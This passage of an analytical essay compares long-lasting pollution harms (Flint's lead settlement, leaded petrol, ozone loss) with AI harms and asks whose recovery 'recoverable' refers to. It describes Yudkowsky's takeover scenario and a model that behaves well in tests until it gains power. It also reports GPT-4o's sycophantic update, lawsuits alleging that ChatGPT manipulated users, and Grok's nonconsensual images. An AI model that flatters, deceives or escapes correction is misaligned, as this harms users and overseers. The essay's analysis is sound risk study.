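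| No blood or bone test | 0.15x |
| Exposure only after July 2016 | 0.1x |

A child with no test therefore gets less than a thirteenth of the top award, even if that child drank the same water as one who gets the full amount. The blood test had to be done by August 2016, ten months after the city returned to Detroit's water, when a child's blood lead could already have fallen a long way. Bone readings can be wrong by several µg/g, enough to put a child in the wrong band. A deficit counts as severe only if it is at least 2 standard deviations below average, or about 30 IQ points. Lead ordinarily lowers IQ by a few points, which is far too little to meet that threshold.

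Deborah Greenspan, the court official who oversees the claims, expected awards to range from about $1,000 to $100,000, according to Michigan Public's *Special Master asks federal judge for permission to start Flint water settlement* (2025). If the top award is $100,000, x is $50,000 and an untested young child gets about $7,500. Michigan Public's *Some Flint water settlement claimants must fix paperwork problems or lose share* (2026) gives a lower range of $400 to $25,000, perhaps because the injury payments so far are first instalments.

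The Flint settlement money has been slow to arrive. Greenspan writes in *Report of the Special Master Regarding the Status of Payments* (2026) that over 85 per cent of the claims first processed lacked required information, so her office obtained thousands of birth certificates, school records and blood test reports itself. Property owners received the first payments in December 2025. By July 2026 just over $26.5 million had been authorized, about 4 per cent of the original fund. Letters for about 4,400 claims from people who were still minors began to go out only in late November, according to WVPE's *Thousands of Flint water settlement claimants may learn award amounts this week* (2026). Most of their money must go into trusts or structured settlements, which pay out over time, so that parents and guardians cannot spend it.

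In Michigan Public's *New batch of Flint water settlement payments released* (2026), Melissa Mays, a resident named in the original lawsuit, said that people wanted money for doctors' bills, home repairs and tutors for their children. Tutoring may well help, as special education did in North Carolina. But a child who was three when the city changed its water source was fifteen by the time the letters went out, far too old for early help. The award cannot restore the IQ points that child may have lost, and the number lost is unknown.

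## What "recoverable" means in arguments about AI

In arguments about AI, "recoverable" usually means that humanity or a country's institutions could recover from a failure, even if the people injured never do. People making these arguments seldom look at individuals as closely as the court official in Flint who works out what compensation each exposed child should get.

### Bostrom's grid

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted risks into a grid of six boxes by scope (the size of the group at risk) and intensity (how badly each member would suffer).

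| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | An existential risk |

An endurable risk can cause great destruction, but the people it hits can recover or cope. A terminal risk kills them or cripples them for good. Whether a risk is endurable depends on whose recovery is in question. Ozone loss is endurable for humanity, but for a patient who dies of a melanoma it caused, it is a personal and terminal risk. Bostrom counts permanent severe brain injury as terminal for one person, though a loss of 4 IQ points would presumably be endurable.

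Bostrom defined existential risks as those that threaten "the entire future of humanity" in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He argued that on many theories of value, even a small reduction in such risks has enormous expected value. The harm from leaded petrol is tiny when measured against all future generations.

Critics have objected to what the grid leaves out. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, argues that Bostrom set the threshold for existential risk unnecessarily high, so that mass suffering short of extinction does not count. IEET's *A New Typology of Risks* points out that a later version of the grid has no place for survivable harms that parents pass on, such as a mutation in egg or sperm cells. Lead that passes from a mother's bones to her fetus is a similar case, though it fades within a generation or two. The critics are right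 about the gaps, but Bostrom designed the grid to pick out risks to everyone's future, which doesn't mean the other boxes are unimportant.

### A first try that has to work

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, argued in 2022 that the most important failure would leave nobody alive to recover from it. He and Nate Soares made the same case in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

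Engineers normally learn by building something, watching it fail and trying again. Yudkowsky expects that developers will at some point run an AI system capable of overpowering humanity. If its goals conflict with human survival, he argues, it will use that ability, and nobody will be left to try again. Developers will have learned only from weaker systems before running it, and methods that worked on those may not work on the stronger one. Their methods therefore have to succeed on the "first critical try". He thinks people could solve the problem with a hundred years and unlimited retries, but does not expect them to get either.

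In this scenario the victims are also the only people who could have corrected the mistake, so it makes no difference whether "recover" refers to society or to individuals.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the scenario. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI causes a disaster by acting against its developer's or user's intent, a "speculative" risk, by which they mean that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They also expect earlier failures to give warning. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with more important work.

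A system might instead behave well in every test and turn harmful only once it had enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models already show some deception, but they treat it as an engineering problem and expect AI to help detect it. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether the failures of weaker systems reveal how stronger ones will fail.

### Resilience and gradual release

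Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest in resilience. They use Marchant and Stevens's definition, under which a resilient system can take shocks while "retaining essentially the same function, structure, feedbacks, and therefore identity". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines resilience similarly, as the ability of "societal systems" to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to harm. Its examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA and planning responses to cyberattacks, and it describes current efforts as uneven and largely untested.

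Both definitions refer to the recovery of a system. The United States kept its institutions, economy and identity throughout the decades of leaded petrol, so it was resilient in this sense, even though the lead injured millions of its children.

Narayanan and Kapoor do consider injured people, and want resilience to reduce the severity of harm as well as its likelihood. The journalist Derek Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) argued that AI might justify extraordinary restrictions on what companies can release. Narayanan and Kapoor restated their position in a reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), arguing that society had dealt with computer worms through bug bounties, better patching and automated testing, without restricting access to computers. But they conceded that the transition was not "smooth or painless", and that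 government intervention could plausibly have reduced the harm to individuals and businesses.

AI developers make a related argument for releasing models gradually. OpenAI has long argued that releasing a series of increasingly capable models gives people time to adapt and lets the company correct mistakes while the stakes are still low. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after external release.

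How well this protects people depends on how soon the harm becomes visible. If new users arrive at a steady rate, the number injured before a company withdraws its product is

injured = n × h × (L + C)

where n is the number of new users a year, h is the share of them whom the product injures, L is the number of years before anyone notices the harm, and C is the number of years it then takes to act. Suppose 10 million people a year start using a product that injures 1 per cent of them. If the company notices within a month and acts within another, about 17,000 people are injured. If the harm takes ten years to notice and five to correct, the figure is 1.5 million.

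Starting with 100,000 users for three months would limit the injuries to about 1,000, but only if the harm showed up within those three months. If it took ten years to appear, the trial would find nothing and the company would release the product to everyone. The harm leaded petrol did to children was also found late. The deaths of refinery workers in 1924 were an early warning about high doses, but researchers detected the loss of a few IQ points in children only when they compared large groups of them.

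Narayanan and Kapoor recognize part of this problem. They note that people can usually trace a car accident to a faulty product, while research on the harms of social media is still inconclusive and contested. They expect some uses of AI to be like cars and others to be like social media. In their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say that resilience should also cover diffuse harms, a point they had not made clear before.

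OpenAI no longer relies on gradual learning alone. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write that people must preserve individual agency and "humanity's control over its own future". According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they want limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, and want developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each capability threshold. They would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control. This is close to accepting that there are failures a company could not learn from afterwards, though they also want to keep building more capable systems.

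### Small harms that add up

Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, doubts that recoverable harms can be separated from unrecoverable ones. People usually treat fraud, surveillance and biased decisions as limited harms that civilization can recover from, and reserve the word "existential" for sudden disasters. Under her "accumulative" hypothesis, the smaller harms gradually weaken society until it collapses after a shock it could once have survived.

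Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis, which traces how a disturbance spreads through connected parts, grows as other parts react, and may finally push the whole system past a threshold. Her example is a thought experiment set in 2040, when fake content has made rational public debate nearly impossible, attackers use networks of household devices against power grids, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. She gives no probabilities or dates for a collapse. The line in her diagram of the process zigzags because society partly recovers after each disruption while becoming more fragile overall. A society that has recovered from several AI failures may therefore be less able to recover from the next.

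Narayanan and Kapoor also think systemic harms deserve more attention than an AI takeover, though they consider these harms extremely serious but unlikely to be existential. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) observes that gradual scenarios like Kasirzadeh's assume, openly or not, that technological progress continues without interruption. The history of pollution gives some reason to doubt that assumption, because governments interrupted the use of leaded petrol and CFCs. This was easier because motorists could switch to unleaded petrol and refrigerator makers to other chemicals. Giving up an AI system that much of the economy depended on might be harder.

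### Society's recovery and the victims' recovery

Whether society can correct course and whether the victims can recover are separate questions, and the answers can differ.

| | The victims can recover | The victims cannot recover |
|---|---|---|
| **Society can correct course** | Ozone loss, for people whose cataract or skin cancer a surgeon can remove | Leaded petrol, for people with lasting brain damage; ozone loss, for people who die of a skin cancer it caused |
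| **Society cannot correct course** | Perhaps a permanent loss of control to AI in which people are otherwise unharmed | Human extinction |

Ozone loss appears twice because it injures people in different ways. The effects of lead may also differ, since part of the rise in blood pressure it causes may reverse as blood lead falls. The lower left box is the most speculative. Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, which could happen while people stayed healthy and comfortable. Some would argue that losing all say over one's society is itself a lasting injury, which would put the example on the right.

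Yudkowsky and Soares are worried about the lower right box. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that keep society in the top row, and Kasirzadeh warns that enough failures in the top row can move society to the bottom row.

### What the pollution record can show

The histories of lead and ozone do not support the premise that society gets only one try. Governments corrected course on leaded petrol after millions of people had already been injured. They also had several tries with ozone, and strengthened the original Montreal Protocol, which Slaper's team projected would have been too weak to prevent a large rise in skin cancer.

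These histories are weak evidence against the premise, too. Lead and CFCs could not resist a ban, and the people they injured could still vote, do research and pass laws. Yudkowsky's argument is about a system that could stop its makers from correcting it. The historical record is also biased, because people can study only the technological disasters that somebody survived. The whole pollution record is therefore consistent with the single-try premise. It would be more useful to know whether the faults of current AI systems predict the faults of more powerful ones.

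The pollution record is much stronger evidence against another inference, that if society recovered, the harm was undone. Blood lead has fallen steeply, but the Dunedin participants with more childhood lead had still not caught up by age 45, and one clear counterexample is enough to defeat a general inference. Neither Narayanan and Kapoor nor Bostrom makes this inference, but a writer can easily slip into it by calling a failure recoverable without saying for whom. Whether a recoverable failure would be acceptable is a moral question that depends partly on how one weighs some people's losses against other people's gains.

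### Whether injured people can still correct course

If an injury is common enough, it might also damage a society's ability to correct itself. Lead is a good test of this in principle, because it affects the brain and reached nearly a whole generation.

The estimated loss of 2.6 IQ points per American in 2015 is about a sixth of a standard deviation, which most institutions would probably not notice. But a small fall in the average has a proportionally larger effect on the number of people with very high or very low scores. If everyone lost 2.6 points, the share of people scoring above 130 would fall by roughly a third, from about 2.3 to 1.5 per cent. That might matter if a society relies on a small number of exceptional scientists to find out what is going wrong, though IQ is only part of what makes a good scientist.

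The United States corrected course, but the officials who began the phase-out in 1974 had mostly grown up before petrol lead peaked, although many had probably been exposed to lead from pipes and paint. The cohorts with the largest losses, born from 1966 to 1975, were then small children or not yet born. The American case therefore provides little evidence about whether a heavily exposed generation can correct its own mistake.

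Later decisions are a better test. Algeria ended sales of leaded petrol in 2021, under officials who had lived with it all their lives. In the same year, when people born around 1970 were old enough to hold senior posts, US health officials lowered the blood lead level at which they recommend follow-up. Exposure at these levels did not prevent correction. It may have slowed correction, but this is hard to establish because neither country has an unexposed counterpart and many other things affect how quickly a government acts.

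The history of lead pollution is also an imperfect guide to AI, because lead injured individual brains but left intact the blood tests, scientific journals and courts that researchers used to prove the harm. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, manipulation and fake content damage people's ability to agree on the facts. A society could then have fewer injured people than the United States had in 1975 and still be worse at identifying what injured them.

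### Rules that test for reversibility

Article 7 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission add new uses of AI to the Act's list of high-risk systems, which have to meet stricter requirements. Under Article 7(2)(i), the Commission must consider, among other factors, how easily people could correct or reverse an outcome with the technical solutions available. Outcomes that harm health, safety or fundamental rights do not count as easily reversible.

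Under that rule, even a cataract that a surgeon could remove would not be easily reversible. This is medically crude, but it prevents anyone from calling a harm to health reversible on the grounds that later generations will be healthy. However, the rule is only one of several factors the Commission considers when deciding whether to change the list, and it does not apply whenever an AI system injures someone.

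Developers can follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code lists harm that is difficult or impossible to reverse among the characteristics that contribute to a systemic risk, but a risk can be systemic without it.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's public summary of how it follows the code, defines systemic risk mainly by severity and scale. The definition includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or more than $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. Leaded petrol would not have met these thresholds, because it injured people gradually, over decades, and the refinery accident of 1924 killed five. OpenAI might still have counted it, since the definition gives these figures only as examples of severe harm.

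The framework also covers harmful manipulation, such as influence operations and election interference. OpenAI calls its approach here exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release is often better than testing before it. Manipulation could weaken a society's ability to correct itself, and its effects may be slow and hard to trace. Monitoring after release may be the only practical way to find them, but by then some people will already have been affected.

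Version 2 of the OpenAI *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, sets out OpenAI's criteria for deciding which serious risks to track and prepare for. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the risk from a capability must be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains that a capability must meet all five criteria.

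The last criterion could exclude slow harms that society can correct, depending on what "irremediable" means. No available treatment restores the IQ points that people lost to leaded petrol, so the harm was irremediable for them. For society as a whole it was remediable, because governments banned the fuel and average IQ is recovering. OpenAI does not specify in the list which meaning it intends. It could remove the ambiguity by stating that a harm is irremediable if the injured people themselves cannot recover.

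The criteria may soon change. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) connects the decision to Astra, a new model that was approaching the framework's critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI was still applying the existing framework on 1 September, when it concluded that Astra had crossed that threshold (*Path to Astra*, 2026).

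## AI harms that outlasted the correction

Companies and governments have withdrawn or restricted several automated systems that reportedly harmed people. Courts or official inquiries have established the harm in some cases, but in others it is still only an allegation.

### A flattering update to ChatGPT

In April 2025 OpenAI changed GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users much more than the company had intended. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see the problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. This correction was far faster than those for lead or CFCs.

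OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model update that validated users' doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The likely cause was a combination of changes, including a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it before launch liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and launched the update anyway.

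About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. At a purely illustrative rate of one user in a million, the update would have led up to 500 people to do something irreversible, and restoring the old model would not have helped them. OpenAI admitted the change in behaviour but did not report what users had done on the model's advice, and there is no good evidence that the update caused lasting harm in the few days it was in use.

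### Lawsuits over suicides and delusions

Most of the lawsuits against OpenAI concern GPT-4o as a product since its launch in May 2024, rather than the April 2025 update alone. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide two weeks before that update. Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old in Montreal, died in July 2025, two months after OpenAI withdrew it. According to her mother's complaint, described in IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*, Carrier had expressed suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT about 41 times since January 2024. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

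Raine's parents sued in August 2025. Castanet's *OpenAI faces 7 lawsuits claiming ChatGPT drove people to suicide, delusions* reports that lawyers filed seven more suits in November, four of them over suicides. Alan Brooks, a 48-year-old in Ontario, survived, but says ChatGPT drew him into delusions, though he had no earlier mental illness, and that he lost money and his reputation as a result. In February 2026 a San Francisco court combined twelve cases for pretrial proceedings. By June there were at least 18. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) reports that two more plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, claimed in October that months of manipulation by ChatGPT had made them psychotic.

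State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida was the first, in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety. Each state sued in its own courts (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). A state could win a case about misleading marketing without showing that ChatGPT had injured a particular user.

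The claims about cause were still allegations in late 2026. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) lists questions that courts have yet to settle, such as whether a chatbot is a product, since product liability law does not cover services. In April 2026, a federal judge allowed another case to go ahead, concerning Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. That ruling was about whether his family could sue in two courts at once, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

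OpenAI denies that it caused Raine's death. It attributes the harm at least partly to his "misuse" of ChatGPT and says the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. The company has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations.

The number of lawsuits doesn't show whether ChatGPT caused any suicides. Worldwide, about 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users were typical of the world's population, around 80,000 of them would die by suicide every year even if the chatbot had no effect. OpenAI reports that 0.15 per cent of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, but this doesn't show cause either, because people who are already in danger may turn to ChatGPT. Chat logs are probably the best evidence on individual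 cases. They record what the person read and when, whereas skin cancer patients have no such record of their exposure to ultraviolet light. But the logs still can't show what the person would have done without the chatbot.

### Dutch families accused of fraud

The harm is much better documented in the Dutch childcare-benefit scandal. For years the tax office wrongly accused parents of fraud and made them repay whole years of childcare allowance, often tens of thousands of euros, over small errors in their paperwork. From 2013 a self-learning risk model helped choose which applications officials checked. The model treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk, as Amnesty International described in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

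The model was only one cause of the harm. Officials decided to demand the money, and for years the courts accepted their very strict reading of the law. Without the model, the tax office would still have ruined some families, though perhaps different ones.

Redress began several years ago and is still under way. The figures below come from two 2026 notices from the Dutch government (Rijksoverheid), *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* and *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes*.

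| Redress for parents, February–March 2026 | |
|---|---|
| People who applied | 69,000 |
| Recognized victims | over 43,000 |
| Minimum payment to a victim | €30,000 |
| Average payment after a full assessment | over €40,000 |
| Claims for further losses, such as a home or a job | about 19,000 |
| Further claims paid | about 3,300 |
| Objections to assessments still open | about 7,400 |

The government wants to make an offer on every further claim by the end of 2027. Four-fifths of parents choose the same foundation to handle their claims. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* reports that the foundation was handling about 300 claims a month and needed to handle at least 675. If it receives four-fifths of the claims outstanding in March, it would need about three and a half years to handle them at 300 a month. A separate committee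 that calculates actual losses had a queue of 9,000 parents. The government expected the queue to take another 15 years to clear, so the government asked those parents to use a faster route. In June 2026 the Council of State, the highest administrative court, found that the tax office's decisions on actual losses had stalled completely, according to Blik op Nieuws' *Rechtbank legt dwangsommen op aan Dienst Toeslagen voor te trage hersteloperatie*.

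Money can in principle make up for a lost car or an unpaid bill, but some of these parents also lost their children. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reports that since 2005 courts have placed more than 3,500 children of wrongly accused parents in care, and that an estimated 5 per cent have returned. In one family, two sisters came home, one after 10 years and 9 months and the other after 11 years and 9 months, time their father said you can never get back. The younger was three months old when she left.

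GGZ Totaal gives a lower count from the national statistics office, of 1,675 children placed since 2015. At the end of 2021, 555 of them were still away from home. Some of the other 1,120 may never have gone back to their parents, because a placement can also end when the child turns eighteen, so these figures may be less hopeful than they look beside the 5 per cent. The count also omits placements before 2015 and those without a court order.

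The number of these placements that the scandal caused is less certain. In 2022, Statistics Netherlands compared affected families with similar ones and found no sign that the accusations had made child protection measures more common. If the families were matched on circumstances that the debts had already worsened, such as income, the comparison would have hidden part of the effect. The scandal may also have led some families to lose their children without visibly changing the average. Reviewing individual files could answer the question for each family, but as of September 2026 the responsible minister had not decided whether to do this.

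*Erfenis van onrecht* (Commissie Toeslagen en Uithuisplaatsingen, 2025), the official committee's report, has "lasting impact" in its subtitle and describes consequences for children that include a damaged relationship with their parents and fewer close relationships with other people. The cabinet adopted measures for these young people in June 2025 and was still reporting on progress in a September 2026 letter (1848.nl, *Voortgang Uithuisplaatsingen Kinderopvangtoeslagaffaire (UHP KOT)*, 2026). The national ombudsman has complained that the government treats redress too much as a financial matter (Welingelichte Kringen, *Ombudsman wil dat toeslagenouders beter geïnformeerd worden*).

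The years these children lost with their parents meet the definition of irreversible harm to a person. The separation may or may not have also damaged their development. Some children do well in foster care, and returning to their parents after ten years can be another upheaval.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which the government ran from 2015 to 2019, used simple arithmetic rather than AI in any useful sense. It divided a welfare recipient's yearly income from tax records by 26 and treated the result as their income in every fortnight of the year. If someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second half, when they correctly claimed benefits, the system would have assumed they earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even while on benefits, and sent them a bill.

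The government conceded in court in November 2019 that such a debt was unlawful, and in 2020 it agreed to refund the money. When Justice Bernard Murphy approved a class action settlement in 2021, he found that the government had unlawfully raised at least A$1.76 billion in debts against about 433,000 people. That settlement included A$112 million in compensation, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

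The scheme may have contributed to deaths, which refunds cannot reverse. The royal commission into it heard from two mothers whose sons had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, and concluded in its 2023 report that there had been other such deaths. A suicide usually has several causes, so nobody can say how many of these people would have died without the scheme. Still, the findings of an official inquiry with access to government records are stronger evidence than the unproven complaints against OpenAI.

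Before Robodebt automated the process, officials checked income by contacting employers, which limited how many debts they could raise in a year. The arithmetic was simple enough for a spreadsheet, so harm at this scale did not require a more capable system. The government could easily switch Robodebt off once it chose to.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, or around 190 a minute, and that about 23,000 of them appeared to show children.

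The total covers sexualised images of people, but the researchers did not see the requests behind them, so they could not tell how many were edits of real people's photographs without consent. Many clearly were, because women found altered pictures of themselves posted in reply to their own messages.

On 9 January 2026 X limited Grok's image tool on the site to paying users, and on 14 January it announced that it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. These limits could at best prevent new images, and anyone who had saved an existing image could still post it elsewhere. The Center reported that 29 per cent of the images of children in its sample were still publicly accessible on X on 15 January.

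The service StopNCII lets victims create a digital fingerprint of an intimate image on their own device so that participating sites can block copies. Since May 2026, American law has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. But neither remedy removes copies from people's phones or from sites that ignore the law, so victims can't be sure that an image won't appear again.

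### How well the pollution mechanisms fit

In most of these cases the harm came quickly. Lead and ultraviolet light also harmed people through slower mechanisms, and the evidence that AI does the same varies widely.

| Mechanism | Closest AI case | Strength of the parallel | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developmental window | Children's use of chatbots | Speculative | Nobody has shown that the same use does less harm to adults |
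| Lasting effect on a birth cohort | Early careers in jobs exposed to AI | Plausible | Researchers dispute the cause, and earnings can recover |
| Stored residue | Images and personal data | Shown for persistence | People can delete copies, though rarely all of them |
| Latency | Effects that appear after a decade or more | Speculative | No known process sets the delay |

### Children and chatbots

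Many children have already had some exposure. Common Sense Media, a child-safety charity, surveyed 1,060 American teenagers in 2025 and found that 72 per cent had used an AI companion at least once and about half used one regularly. The parents of Mathias Habib, who died by suicide at 15, argue in one of the October 2026 lawsuits that developing minds are not equipped to handle ChatGPT.

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school to practise maths with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, with a version that gave hints instead of answers, or with their usual books and notes. Pupils with the ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better in practice than those with books and notes, but 17 per cent worse in an exam taken without the chatbot. Pupils with the hint-giving version also did much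 better in practice, and did about as well in the exam as those with books and notes.

This is good evidence that a chatbot can leave pupils worse off after they stop using it, but the exam came straight after the practice. The researchers did not test whether the gap lasted a month or into adulthood. Pupils can learn missed material later, so the loss need not last as the harm from lead has. To show a developmental window, researchers would also have to compare age groups and find that the same use harms younger people more.

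Some uses of AI help young children. Ying Xu and colleagues reported in 2022 that children aged three to six understood a story better when a conversational program asked them questions about it, and that they gained about as much as when an adult asked the questions. A product's design seems to matter at least as much as hours of use, so "exposure to chatbots" is a poor research category, unlike exposure to lead.

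### Early careers

Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University reported in August 2026 that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. Their 2025 version, which used payroll records, had put the relative decline at 13 per cent. They did not find widespread job losses.

Other researchers blame remote work for the decline. The jobs most exposed to AI can often be done from home, and a firm whose staff rarely meet may be less willing to train beginners. The Stanford team found in 2025 that the decline was not limited to jobs suited to remote work, which weakens this explanation but does not rule it out. Nobody randomly assigned AI to employers, and researchers still don't know how much of the gap AI caused.

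If the gap is real, some of it may last for years for these workers. In a 2010 study of American men who left college between 1979 and 1989, Lisa Kahn found that each extra percentage point of unemployment at graduation was associated with wages 6 to 7 per cent lower at first and still 2.5 per cent lower fifteen years later. Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz (2012) found smaller effects in Canada. Graduates there partly recovered by moving to better employers, and the average loss faded within about ten years, though it could be permanent for less advantaged graduates.

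Population turnover could hide such losses, as it does with lead. Everyone aged 22 to 25 leaves that age group within four years. If employers resumed their earlier hiring of beginners in 2030, employment in that age group would soon look normal, while people who were 23 in 2026 might still earn less at 35. To detect that loss, researchers would have to follow the 2026 group and compare its earnings at each age with those of people who had started work earlier or in less exposed jobs.

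The parallel with lead fails in two ways. Nobody has withdrawn or corrected the technology, so it is too early to say whether the harm will outlast a correction. A lower wage is also much easier to remedy than a brain injury, since governments can pay for training or subsidise first jobs, and workers can move to other fields.

### Copies and records that stay

The AI equivalent of stored residue is often a copy that someone has kept. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, a public list of links to more than five billion images, included over a thousand links to confirmed images of child sexual abuse. LAION, the organization behind the list, withdrew it and published a cleaned version in August 2024. But developers had already trained image generators on the original list, and people had downloaded those models to their own computers, where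 LAION could not change them.

Saved copies of an AI-generated image, like lead stored in bone, can keep causing new exposure after the original source has closed. A doctor can roughly estimate how much of today's bone lead will remain in 2040, but an image may disappear in a day or last indefinitely. Lead also cannot multiply, while a single surviving copy of an image can become a million again.

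Records can also persist when an institution keeps using them or won't let the person see them. The Dutch tax office kept a list of suspected fraudsters that covered more than a quarter of a million people, and shared some of the information with other agencies before closing the list in 2020. A parent who asked in 2021 for the file the government held on him had still not received it when the ombudsman reported on his complaint. By then, the government had stopped issuing such files. Without their files, people can't check whether an old error is still affecting a decision about them.

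### What could not be visible yet

ChatGPT became public on 30 November 2022, so nobody has yet grown from infancy to adulthood with chatbots like it. A child born that year will not turn 38, the age at which the Dunedin study first compared adult IQs, until 2060, although effects on school results or mental health could be visible much sooner.

Economic harm can also take years to appear. Hannes Schwandt and Till von Wachter reported in 2020 that Americans who entered the job market during the recession of the early 1980s had higher death rates starting in their late thirties, partly from heart disease, lung cancer, liver disease and drug overdoses. If the AI employment gap had a similar effect on people who are 23 now, the higher death rates would begin to appear around 2040. This is speculative, since it assumes that AI caused the gap, that the gap will last, and that its effects will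 resemble those of a general recession.

Researchers had a model to project the delay before skin cancers appeared, but no such model exists for harm from chatbots. The absence of visible harm after four years is therefore weak evidence of safety, though it is not evidence of hidden harm either.

### Dose, cause and redress

Lead research advanced because researchers could compare blood lead levels across cities and decades. AI exposure has no equivalent measure. Hours of use do not reflect what a chatbot wrote, and the product keeps changing. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in its first year, so two people with the same hours of use may have had quite different exposures. Employment studies measure how exposed a type of job is in theory, or how often people use AI for its tasks, instead of what happened to a particular worker.

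AI companies have a record of each conversation, whereas petrol companies had no comparable record of people's exposure to lead. With users' consent and privacy protections, researchers could use these logs to measure a dose defined in advance, such as the number of messages in which a model endorsed a false belief, and then follow the users for years. They could also compare people who receive a new version weeks before others in a staged release. If the order were random, this comparison would give better evidence of cause than the studies of lead in people, but it would miss harms that appear late.

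Some of these injuries can be redressed, unlike lead's effect on the brain. A government can cancel a false debt, and an employer can hire someone who missed out on a first job. But redress depends on identifying the victims, and it can be slow even then. The Dutch government knew the names and addresses of the parents it had accused, yet it is still working through their claims more than five years after the cabinet resigned.
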